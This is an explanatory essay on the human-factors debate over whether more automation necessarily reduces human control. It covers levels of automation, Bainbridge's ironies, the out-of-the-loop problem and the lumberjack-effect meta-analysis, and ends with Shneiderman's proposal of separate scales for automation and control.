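# Does more automation mean less human control? The trade-off assumption and its critics

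## What the trade-off assumption says and where it came from

Automation is the use of machines to do work, including sensing and deciding, that a person did or could do. Engineers and psychologists have argued since the 1950s over how much of a job to hand to the machine, and many of them have pictured the choice as a point on a line, with full human control at one end and full automation at the other. Taken literally, this picture implies that more automation necessarily means less human control, which is the trade-off assumption. Critics also call it the zero-sum assumption, after games in which one side wins exactly what the other loses. The most persistent critic is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and the founding director of its Human-Computer Interaction Lab. He thinks that the assumption is false and that it has stopped designers from imagining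 better machines.

The trade-off assumption holds that people lose control as automation increases. Someone who heats a house with a hand-fed stove decides when to add fuel, how much to add and when to let the fire die. A furnace with a thermostat regulates the heat automatically, even while the resident sleeps. According to the assumption, the resident has given up control for convenience, and in one respect that is plainly right, because nobody in the house now decides when the burner fires. But the resident wanted a warm room, and the thermostat lets them choose a temperature, change it later or switch the heating off. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, counts this as better control of the home, with more automation than before.

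Human control here means a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a system, including by redirecting or stopping it. Researchers disagree about which part of that ability matters most. A resident with a thermostat has gained a good deal of power over the temperature but no longer takes part in the steps that produce it, so whether the thermostat increases or reduces their control depends partly on which of these one cares about.

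The word autonomy is more confusing because writers often use it interchangeably with automation. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) distinguish two everyday senses of autonomy in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. Self-sufficiency is how much a machine can do without help, such as a Roomba vacuuming a room unassisted. Self-directedness is how free a machine is from outside control, and a Mars rover closely directed by NASA engineers has very little. A thermostat is highly self-sufficient but hardly self-directed.

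The trade-off is true by definition for self-directedness, because a machine free of all outside control is also free of its user's control. The dispute is over whether it also holds for self-sufficiency, that is, whether a machine that can do more of the work without help must therefore leave its user with less control.

### Ten levels for a single decision

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, drew up a list of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A designer who follows such a list gives each function to either a person or a machine. By the 1970s, according to Thomas Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people commonly thought of whole systems in a similar either/or way, as automated or not. Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and William Verplank proposed their levels of automation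 to counter that notion.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Fully manual operation was tedious and prone to error, and engineers of the day had neither the devices nor the understanding to build fully autonomous robots. The levels were a way to show designers the range of partly automated arrangements between the two.

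Most readers know the levels from a ten-line version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, put into circulation. In paraphrase it runs:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help: the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
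| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it sees fit |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

For example, an air traffic controller may have two aircraft on converging courses. At level 1, the controller notices the conflict, works out a turn for one aircraft and radios the pilot. At level 4, the software proposes one turn, but the aircraft stay on course until the controller radios a pilot. At level 5, the controller presses a key to accept the proposal and the software transmits it. At level 6, the software announces the turn and transmits it after, say, fifteen seconds unless the controller objects. At level 7, the controller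 learns about the turn only after the software has transmitted it. At level 10, the software ignores the controller.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of the controller's silence. If the controller is busy with another aircraft, the level 5 system does nothing and the level 6 system acts. Above level 7, the computer's authority to act hardly changes, and the levels differ mostly in how much the person is told. The ladder therefore ranks both who decides and who knows, and a loss of either counts as a step in the same direction.

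Sheridan has never treated the number of steps as fixed. In *Automation as alien*, an article for people who work in aviation, Sheridan (2014) gave a nine-step version without the old level 9 and reported that decision aids at levels 2 to 5 were then appearing at controllers' workstations.

### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. Parasuraman and his co-authors therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system is described by four levels instead of one.

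An air traffic controller's software might automatically collect every radar return and flight plan (a high level of automation at the first stage) and predict which pairs of aircraft will come too close (high at the second), but leave it entirely to the controller to choose a turn (low at the third) and radio it to the pilot (low at the fourth). Another system might make no predictions and wait for the controller to choose a turn, then transmit it and check that the aircraft complies. It isn't obvious which system is more automated. Researchers who rank such systems use a convention called the degree of automation, which counts a system as more automated if the machine does more within a stage or takes over later stages.

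The four-stage model only partly escapes the trade-off. It allows a person to keep the decision while the machine does nearly all the looking and calculating, so it departs considerably from "more automation, less control" as a rule about whole systems. But within each stage it keeps the old scale, on which more automation is still treated as less control for the person.

Shneiderman is harsher and thinks the stages refine the discussion but leave intact the underlying message that full automation is the goal. That reading is hard to reconcile with the model's stated purpose. Parasuraman and colleagues offered it as a basis for deciding "which system functions should be automated and to what extent", which would be a pointless question if the answer were always full automation. They also warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it.

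### What the short list left out

The table in the 1978 report was three pages long, unlike the ten lines that most people cite. Next to the description of each level, it had one column for what the person does and another for what the computer does, with arrows between the columns to show which actions led to which. Johnson and colleagues, who went back to the original, describe the result as a small causal diagram.

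Sheridan and Verplank built the entries in those columns from a handful of elements: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the other party what happened. At level 1 the person gets the options, selects one and starts the action. Around the middle of the scale the computer does all three, and the person's column contains requests and an approval. The person does less of the task there but has new duties, because at level 1 there was no one else whose choice needed approval. The short list omits the person's column. Nearly every line describes what the computer does, and the person appears mainly as someone the computer asks, informs or ignores.

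Later writers also shortened the table's heading. Sheridan and Verplank had titled the table "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step", so level 10 meant that the computer handled one step by itself, not that it ran an airport or drove a car without a driver. A footnote in the original also allowed for other variations. Later writers dropped these qualifications, and many labeled the two ends "low" and "high", which makes a set of design options look like a measuring scale.

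Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table has no "stop" among its elements, even though its description of level 6 has the computer inform the person in plenty of time to stop it. Their list of the elements also doesn't include one for redirecting the computer halfway through. These omissions matter if control includes stopping and redirecting, because a designer could improve both without changing the system's level on the scale.

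Sheridan and Verplank also made a forecast in the 1978 report that fits badly with the idea that the human role gradually disappears as machines advance. They wrote that computers might replace some human functions but would place greater demands on others, so the need for good interaction between people and computers would "increase, not diminish".

In 2000 Sheridan wrote with some surprise that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the lost heading, since researchers had applied a scheme for one decisive step to whole systems and teams. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction* Sheridan responded to the complaint that the levels give designers no guidance, saying that the original paper was never meant to give any. This is a fair defence of the 1978 report, but not of his 2000 paper with Parasuraman and Wickens, which did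 aim to help designers decide what to automate. He later grew more doubtful about that project as well. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarised a journal issue on the framework in which he argued that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective".

### Who states the assumption, and who only implies it

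If the originator of the scale meant so little by it, the critics may be attacking a belief that nobody holds. Shneiderman's wording gives this suspicion some support, because he describes the levels as implying or perpetuating the trade-off, not asserting it. He writes that the ten levels suggest that more automation must mean less human control, and he calls this message "implicit". He finds the same message in the six driving levels of SAE, the automotive engineers' society. He told TechTalks, in a remark printed by The Next Web (2022), that such levels perpetuate "the misguided idea that it is a zero-sum game".

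If a single line represents both automation and human control, a system's position on it can be written as a number *a*, from 0 for no automation and full human control to 1 for full automation and no human control. Control is then 1 − *a*, whatever the system is like, so the line has no place for a device with high levels of both. The line isn't evidence for a trade-off, because it would look the same if none existed. People who use it have chosen a way to draw automation and control, and may or may not believe that more of one means less of the other.

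Some writers do hold this belief, or come close to it. Shneiderman admits that the one-dimensional line appeared in many articles and textbooks, "including my own". In his lecture slides, Shneiderman (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, he traces his change of mind through two editions of his textbook *Designing the User Interface*. For the first edition, in 1986, he gives the phrase "Balancing automation & human control" and draws a line between the two. For the sixth, thirty years later, the phrase is "Ensuring human control while increasing automation". This is good evidence that a leading specialist in interface design once thought this way, but it doesn't show how many of his colleagues did.

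Sheridan insists that staying in the loop is "not a binary choice", but he still puts full automation and full human control at opposite ends of a line. He wrote in the 2014 article that much research implies "some intermediate level between full automation" and full human control works best. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) likewise uses levels to designate "the degree of human operator and computer control", and discusses middle levels as a way to keep operators involved and aware of what the system is doing. Both present the line as a practical guide for people designing a cockpit or control room, and neither contains an argument that automation and human control could never increase together.

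Other researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, build the trade-off into a definition. They place a system on the continuum according to both the machine's autonomy and responsibility, which are greatest at the top, and the person's physical and mental activity, which is greatest at the bottom. This definition makes the trade-off explicit and nearly guarantees it, but only for activity. The resident with a thermostat is certainly less active than the one with a stove, but showing that this resident also has less control takes a further argument.

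Shneiderman's main example from industry is weaker than he suggests. Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), which advises product designers, contains the sentence "there's an essential balance between automation and user control", and he takes this to mean that designers must choose between them. But the next sentence, in the chapter *Feedback + Control*, advises designers to let people adapt the output, edit it or turn it off, all of which add control without removing any automation. The chapter does use the language of a trade-off when it lists occasions when people will "give up control", such as when a task is unpleasant or unsafe. However, Shneiderman himself quotes a passage in which Google's designers accept that automation and help for the user can "work together". The guidebook speaks loosely of a trade-off, but its practical advice suggests that designers can provide both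 automation and control.

The habit has lasted in softer forms. Google's more recent principles, as listed in Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), recommend an "appropriate level of user autonomy" and note that people like to stay in control of which tasks their tools carry out, how, and to what end. A current textbook, *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*, introduces automation with the questions of who does which task and how much to automate. One can ask both questions without believing in a trade-off, although the second invites an answer on a single scale.

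Human factors specialists did not feel that Shneiderman's 2022 book had caught them in an error. HFES's *Book Review* (2022), published by their professional society, welcomed him as a "kindred spirit" and said he echoes points the field has made for forty years. It described his framework, which puts automation and human control on separate axes, as a goal and not a necessary trade-off, and raised no objection. The reviewer took his real audience to be computer scientists, which seems about right. Few of these writers state the strict assumption explicitly, but a good many have drawn it in diagrams or taken it for granted in how they framed a question.

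### Usually or necessarily

Much of the dispute rests on the difference between claiming that more automation often goes with less human control and claiming that it necessarily does. The two claims need different evidence. The second is false if, for even one task, a more automated design leaves the person with at least as much control as a less automated one. The first could still be true if such designs were exceptions, so refuting it would take a fair sample of real systems. A long record of accidents in which operators lost control of automated machines can show that the trade-off is common or dangerous, but not that it is unavoidable.

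A counterexample is sound only if "control" keeps the same meaning throughout. Someone who defends the strict claim can always answer the thermostat example by saying that the resident no longer controls the burner. That is true, but if every transfer of work counts as a loss of control, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing about what people can get their machines to do. Critics can also choose a convenient definition, by counting only the kind of control that a favourite device provides. Shneiderman's *Rising above the Levels of Automation* (2022), a chapter of his book, attacks "the assumption of a zero-sum situation", and a few well-chosen devices may be enough to refute that assumption. They would not refute the weaker claim, which should be the greater concern for a person who has to fly the aircraft or supervise the pump.

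Researchers hold three competing positions on the trade-off. Its defenders argue that, whatever a clever design may achieve in principle, in practice people who hand over more of a task lose some of their ability to understand it and take it back. Shneiderman holds that automation and human control are two separate scales, and that for many tasks a good design scores high on both. Johnson, Bradshaw and their colleagues would drop such scales and have designers work on interdependence, the ways a person and a machine doing one job rely on each other's information and actions.

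## The case that automation does cost people control

An operator with an override button is allowed to take over from a machine, but defenders of the trade-off doubt that the operator will do it well. To step in successfully, a person has to know what the system is doing, remember how to do the job by hand and be paying attention at the right moment. People mostly keep up these abilities by doing the work. Once a machine does it for them, their knowledge goes out of date and their skill fades, which makes the override less useful.

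Control, in the ordinary sense, includes being able to redirect and stop a machine, which matters most when the machine goes wrong. Defenders of this argument claim that automation leaves people less able to do either. They can still accept that a resident with a thermostat usually gets the warm room they want.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the argument. It is mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room look after flows, temperatures and pressures. Bainbridge argues that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers can only automate the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator keeps whatever is left, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has planned as a job. Most of this work is watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

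Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. The veteran may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. Because something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator takes over, they need more skill than they would to run the process normally.

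Controlling a plant also requires knowing how it behaves. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

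Operators also need knowledge of the plant's current state, which goes out of date within hours. Those running a plant by hand know what it is doing and what they will need to do next. Bainbridge noted that they might arrive in the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge. Someone who has to take over from a failing machine does not have that time.

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This limit is also relevant to people who spend their day approving an AI agent's actions. Engineers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

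Even an operator who stays alert cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, faster and with more factors taken into account, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why anyone should trust it to overrule them. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". It is the hardest part of her argument to answer, because practice can restore a lost skill but cannot enable a person to check a calculation that was always beyond them. The problem gets worse as the computer improves.

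Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators, because operators of a more reliable system step in less often and so get less practice.

Bainbridge thought these losses were avoidable. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to save the process. Where a person must check the computer's decisions, she said, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. This last remedy involves a trade-off, since it gives up some of what the machine could do, whereas simulator practice requires only time and money.

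She also cited evidence that automation sometimes helps people think. In one study, pilots flying on autopilot reported planning more during an emergency with the aircraft itself, presumably because they didn't also have to fly it by hand. They reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, apparently because the autopilot was already dealing with those conditions.

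### Out of the loop

Bainbridge relied on reasoning and a few older studies. Researchers later named the condition she described the out-of-the-loop problem and began to measure it. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation or decision. The system then failed, and people had to manage without it. Low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what is going on and what will happen next, was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

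Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who works out a route has to consider where they are, what lies ahead and why one turn is better than another, but someone who reads a recommended route can accept it without doing any of this. If they are right, showing people more information will not fully solve the problem, because people could have the same facts on the screen and still take in less. The experiment also showed that the loss depended heavily on how much control the operator kept, which suggested that designers could limit the loss.

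Automation can also take up the attention it is supposed to save. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers*, a paper about training people to use partly automated cars, Casner and Hutchins (2019) recalled that working with cockpit automation sometimes strained pilots' ability to pay attention, and that the automation was often what distracted them.

### Eighteen experiments and the lumberjack effect

By the early 2010s, experimental results conflicted on whether more automation left people worse off after a failure. Endsley and Kiris favoured intermediate levels. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They were testing what they called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In his NASA talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*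 (2021), Wickens said that automation helps while it is correct and hurts when it fails. According to the lumberjack effect, both the help and the harm should grow as the degree of automation rises.

The team first ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at 0. This method cannot rank a system that does much of the analysis and little of the choosing against one that does the reverse, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison. The team then ranked the results under each system, treating two systems as tied unless the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them.

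Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. A pair of conditions agrees if the one with more automation also has the higher score, and disagrees if it has the lower score. Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. It runs from −1, when the two rankings are opposite, to +1, when they match.

For example, an experiment might compare three degrees of automation and find that people did significantly better with the highest than with either of the others, which did not differ. In two of the three pairs, people did better with more automation, and the third pair is tied. With the adjustment for ties, tau is 2 divided by the square root of 3 × 2, or 0.816. Tau does not measure how much better people did, so a tiny improvement and a huge one both give 0.816 if both are significant.

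Onnasch and her colleagues averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted:

| Measure | Experiments | Mean tau | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Main task by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| A second task done at the same time, while the automation works | 8 | +.291 | .042 |
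| Workload that people reported | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The benefit in routine operation is by far the most consistent of these results, with only one of the 16 experiments going the other way. The harm after a breakdown is less consistent, with a negative tau in five of nine experiments. The workload result narrowly misses the usual cut-off of .05, and in two experiments people reported considerably more work with more automation. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change significantly in four and rose in two.

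The awareness figure also needs some care because it partly measures performance. Some experimenters had asked people directly what was going on, but the team also counted certain mistakes, such as following wrong advice from the machine, as signs of poor awareness. Those mistakes are already failures of performance, so the table counts some poor performance twice.

The team concluded that routine performance and workload "directly trade off" with the potential loss of awareness, so any division of the work can serve only one or the other. They also rejected the advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase seemed to add some risk and they could see no level below which the benefits came without added risk.

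They did find that one step, from diagnosis to recommendation, seemed to matter more than the rest. Hospital software, for example, might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver the drug through a pump. Once it recommends a treatment, it has gone from helping a person understand the situation to choosing what to do. Six of the 18 experiments compared systems on either side of this boundary, and their average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team's explanation was similar to Endsley and Kiris's, that choosing an action oneself keeps one's knowledge of the situation fresh. They advised that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if a bad recovery would be dangerous.

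This is the most useful finding for a designer, but it rests on only two of the six experiments, because the others didn't measure performance after a breakdown. Those two had taus of −.816 and −1, and both came from a group that included Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey. The boundary may well be real, and the explanation is plausible, but −.90 looks like much stronger evidence than it is.

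### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later called the shortage of real operators in complex workplaces an "obvious drawback" of the meta-analysis. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology thought the problem was more serious than that.

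In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined the 18 experiments and found only four with participants who weren't students. One of these gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, with working air traffic controllers, measured what happened after the automation broke down, and it showed no significant effect on that or anything else. They accepted that the meta-analysis might predict how people behave in simple settings, but saw little evidence that it applied to a flight deck or a power station.

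However, a tie in these rankings is weak evidence of no effect, because small experiments can miss real differences. Endsley later pointed out that one of the four experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition. The 20 air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but chance could easily explain a difference that size (*p* = .14). There was too little evidence on professionals to support either side.

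The two critics had better evidence of their own. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported an experiment with licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews used software that leads operators through the plant's written procedures, at four settings from manual to highly automated. Each scenario began with a routine test of about half an hour, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves in the pressure relief system. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, which the crew could deal with by closing a separate block valve. The stuck valve caused trouble again when the experimenters disturbed the plant, and once more when the reactor finally shut down automatically.

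The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Neither their workload nor their handling of the stuck valve changed significantly.

The crews were less comfortable than these results suggest. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, include the operators' own ratings. With more automation, operators reported worse cooperation with the system and more trouble from being out of the loop. Both effects were statistically clear, and the slides list both as support for the lumberjack effect. The 2020 abstract omits them.

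The slides also describe an earlier nuclear experiment, run in 2002, in which more automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not measurably worsen awareness, workload or the handling of failures. Onnasch and her colleagues had thought such a benefit without a drawback unlikely. But the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone instead of in crews, and didn't have to use the software. In a further study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and identified 17 probable cases, but concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

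### Did the automation fail, or the plant?

Wickens and his colleagues replied in 2020 with five objections to the main nuclear experiment. The most important was that the valve had failed in the simulator while the procedure software kept working. The lumberjack effect is about people who lose the help of an automatic system, or get bad help from it. One would expect working software that helps crews manage faults to be of some use when a fault occurs. On this view, Wickens and his colleagues could accept the results and still say that nobody had tested their prediction.

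Their complaint about how awareness was measured was nearly as serious. After each scenario, the experimenters had asked operators to rate the importance of various plant measurements, then compared their ratings with experts'. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open or shut. Someone taking over a plant needs to know its current state, which the ratings did not measure.

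The other objections were about how much the experiment could show. With eight crews, it might have missed a real difference in how well they handled the fault. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and handling failures. Wickens and his colleagues also thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' ratings too readily, since the ratings were the most direct evidence on the question.

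Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They conceded that the experiment may have had too little statistical power, added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or performance. They also thought it unfair of Wickens's side to be so strict about one measure of awareness when the meta-analysis had counted operators' mistakes as a measure of awareness too. Both points are reasonable. But the added data came from the same series of experiments, in which equipment such as a valve failed rather than the automation software, so they could not show how operators respond when the software itself fails.

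*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers had never properly settled what an automation failure is. Experimenters usually make an automatic function stop without explanation. In real accidents, the automation may work as designed but receive false data from a sensor, or keep running in conditions it wasn't designed for. The nuclear scenario was partly like this, because the stuck valve left the procedure software unable to continue to its next step. For a crew in the control room, whether to say the software had "failed" at that point is largely a question of terminology.

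In one of the fifteen commentaries that followed, Endsley accepted that the stuck valve was a realistic kind of automation failure, which weakened the main objection from Wickens's side, but she agreed with the other four. She added that each crew had faced a stuck valve in all four scenarios and could hardly have been surprised by the last. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews had not simply learned what to do, since some never found the block valve solution and others applied it late. This answers the suggestion that the task had become too easy, but not Endsley's point about surprise. Another commentator noted that people are often poor at detecting a first failure and improve with later ones. This matters because an operator in a well-run plant may never see a second failure.

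Endsley also disagreed with Skraaning and Jamieson about what would refute the lumberjack effect. She argued that the effect is probabilistic, so a few experiments that don't find it prove little. She also cited a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents linked to automation, 58 per cent of which she attributed to people being out of the loop or unaware. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the model predicts an effect of automation in general, so its supporters should either demonstrate the effect in realistic workplaces or say where it applies. Endsley is right that a few null results cannot refute a tendency. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which automation helped the crew avoid one, so it cannot show how strong the tendency is. Skraaning and Jamieson's demand seems fair for anyone who presents the effect to designers as a general rule.

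None of the commentators defended the way laboratories usually simulate failures, and the dispute has since moved to situation awareness. Some critics argue that measures of awareness barely predict how well people perform, in which case a loss of awareness would matter little. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) argues that these critics chose their evidence selectively. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that people with better awareness did moderately better at their tasks. That supports the link between awareness and performance, but whether automation reduces the awareness of trained professionals remains an open question.

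### Levels as a design aid

Designers have to decide how much to automate even if researchers disagree, and several people on Wickens's side of the dispute say the levels of automation help them do so. David Kaber, who had worked with Endsley on the 1999 study of intermediate levels, defended the levels in a 2018 journal issue on the subject. According to a reply by Jamieson and Skraaning, he admitted that experiments with levels had given inconsistent results. But he considered the levels "handy", thought it unwise to discard them with no replacement ready, and took the car industry's adoption of a similar scheme as a sign that they were useful. He proposed a more finely divided scheme backed by better data. Evan Byrne, another contributor quoted in EE World's summary of the issue, also expected that a better understanding of how people behave with automation would strengthen the models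 and help designers.

Endsley states her position in the title of her paper in the issue, which SA Technologies lists as *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*. Her experiment with Kiris supplies a reason. If the amount of control operators keep affects how much awareness they lose, designers need a way to describe that amount. Wickens and his colleagues similarly offered their 2020 reply as help for designers "deciding upon the appropriate level of automation to deploy".

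Jamieson and Skraaning asked how useful a model can be if it predicts badly. They mocked the idea that a 65-year-old concept was still in its infancy, and noted that several airlines had tried fixed levels of automation and given them up. Jamieson also described a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker, whose group had discussed the levels over five or six meetings, asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes.

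These objections count against using the levels to forecast how people will perform, but they count less against the more modest use of levels as a vocabulary. The conference paper *Designing by Degree* treats levels as part of a "shared language" for design teams. A team can use levels 5 and 6 to distinguish software that waits for approval from software that acts unless someone objects, without believing that level 6 always leaves people less aware than level 5, or that moving from level 5 to level 6 reduces a person's total control by a fixed amount.

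### Two trade-offs

Onnasch and her colleagues found a trade-off between how well people do while automation works and how well they do after it breaks down. The trade-off assumption is about a different one, between automation and human control. The two are easy to confuse because in both, something gets worse for the person as automation increases, but the first can exist without the second.

In an invented example, an operator working by hand gets 90 batches in 100 right. With an automatic aid, the operator gets 99 in 100 right when the aid works but, being out of practice, only 60 in 100 when it doesn't. If the aid is out of action for 1 batch in 100, the operator averages about 98.6 in 100, far better than working by hand. The operator would do better without the aid only if it were out of action for more than about 23 batches in 100. This assumes that every spoiled batch is equally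 serious, which would not be true in a nuclear plant.

This operator gets the result they want more often than before, but is much worse at getting it when they have to take over. Someone who thinks of control mainly as getting reliable results will say that it has increased, while someone who thinks of it mainly as being able to take over will say that it has fallen. The experiments do not show which answer is right, because they measured the two kinds of performance and not control as a whole.

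In laboratory tasks, people who have had more automation tend to do worse when they suddenly have to take over, and the loss may be greatest when the machine has been choosing the actions. Being able to take over is part of control on any sensible definition, so these people have lost some control, even if they have an override button. The evidence that trained professionals suffer the same loss in complex workplaces is mixed. The loss does not always appear even in the laboratory, which counts against the claim that it is unavoidable.

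These experiments barely cover other parts of control. The researchers chose the goal, so participants couldn't set a different one, as the resident with a thermostat can. The meta-analysis also doesn't measure how easily people could redirect a machine that was working properly but doing something they didn't want. It ranks systems on the assumption that everything except the automation stays the same. But a designer who automates more of a task can also give people better displays, an undo command or a quicker way to change the machine's course, and the ranking cannot show what happens then.

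## Shneiderman's case for treating control and automation as two scales

A designer can automate more of a task and give people better controls in the same product. Shneiderman thinks good designers do this routinely, so he proposes rating a system separately on how much the machine does and how much control the person has. He traces this approach to a public argument about software in 1997.

### The debate with Pattie Maes

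Early that year Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes, a professor at the MIT Media Laboratory, at two conferences on user interfaces. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Maes built software agents, programs that learn a person's habits and interests, act without waiting for a command and keep running while the person does something else. One of them, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, lower the price only near the end of two months and accept no less than $9. The agent then negotiated with buyers or with their agents. Maes thought people would have to delegate tasks to agents because the web was vast and always changing and most of its new users had no training.

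Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at things on a screen, act in quick, reversible steps and see the effect at once. His FilmFinder displayed 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity. Users moved a slider to remove films that were too long or pressed a button to keep only dramas, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left. He argued that people who can see what is happening and predict what their actions will do are in control and can therefore take responsibility for the outcome.

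Maes accepted a mild version of the trade-off. "I think you do give up some control when you deal with an agent", she said, and compared it to leaving a car with a mechanic. She tells the mechanic what to fix but doesn't know how they will do it, and she doesn't mind because it saves her time. But she denied that delegating means giving up all control. She said users must understand what an agent does and be able to bypass it.

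Shneiderman conceded "half a point" to Maes by distinguishing two levels of a program. He said the part that users see should be predictable, but the algorithms underneath could adapt freely. For example, when a driver turns the key and presses the accelerator, the engine adjusts to the temperature and the fuel mixture, but the car still does what the driver expects. When an audience member asked how much autonomous behaviour he would allow, Shneiderman said he favoured more automation if it made users more productive and preserved "their sense of control and their responsibility".

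This already contains most of the two-scale view, without the chart. *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman* (2024), a review in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, attributes Shneiderman's change of perspective to the consequences of pursuing automation, such as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Such accidents may have made him more insistent, but he held the main idea nearly twenty years before that crash.

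Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the chapter *Automation* of their textbook, report that both speakers came to agree that users should be able to manipulate agents directly. Hornbæk and colleagues connect this agreement with mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the next step. Maes had described one during the debate, a FilmFinder with an agent that highlights the parts of the display most likely to interest the user. Such an agent adds automation while leaving all the sliders in place for the user.

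Both speakers tended to switch between talking about having control and about feeling in control. Maes said that users must "never feel out of control", and Shneiderman spoke of a sense of control. A person may feel in control of a machine that they could not stop in an emergency, so a survey of satisfied users would be weak evidence for either side.

### Two axes

Shneiderman drew the chart in his 2020 paper and made it the centre of his 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*. Automation runs from low on the left to high on the right, and human control from low at the bottom to high at the top. His examples fall into four quadrants:

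| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano, bicycle | Phone camera, elevator |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

The old one-dimensional scale would be a diagonal across this chart, from the piano to the airbag. On that scale, a designer who sets automation at 0.9 has to accept human control of 0.1. The chart lets the designer combine the same level of automation with any level of control from 0 to 1, including 0.9.

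Shneiderman's chart, like the single line it replaces, is only a way of drawing automation and control, so his case depends on the devices he places in the upper right, where both are high.

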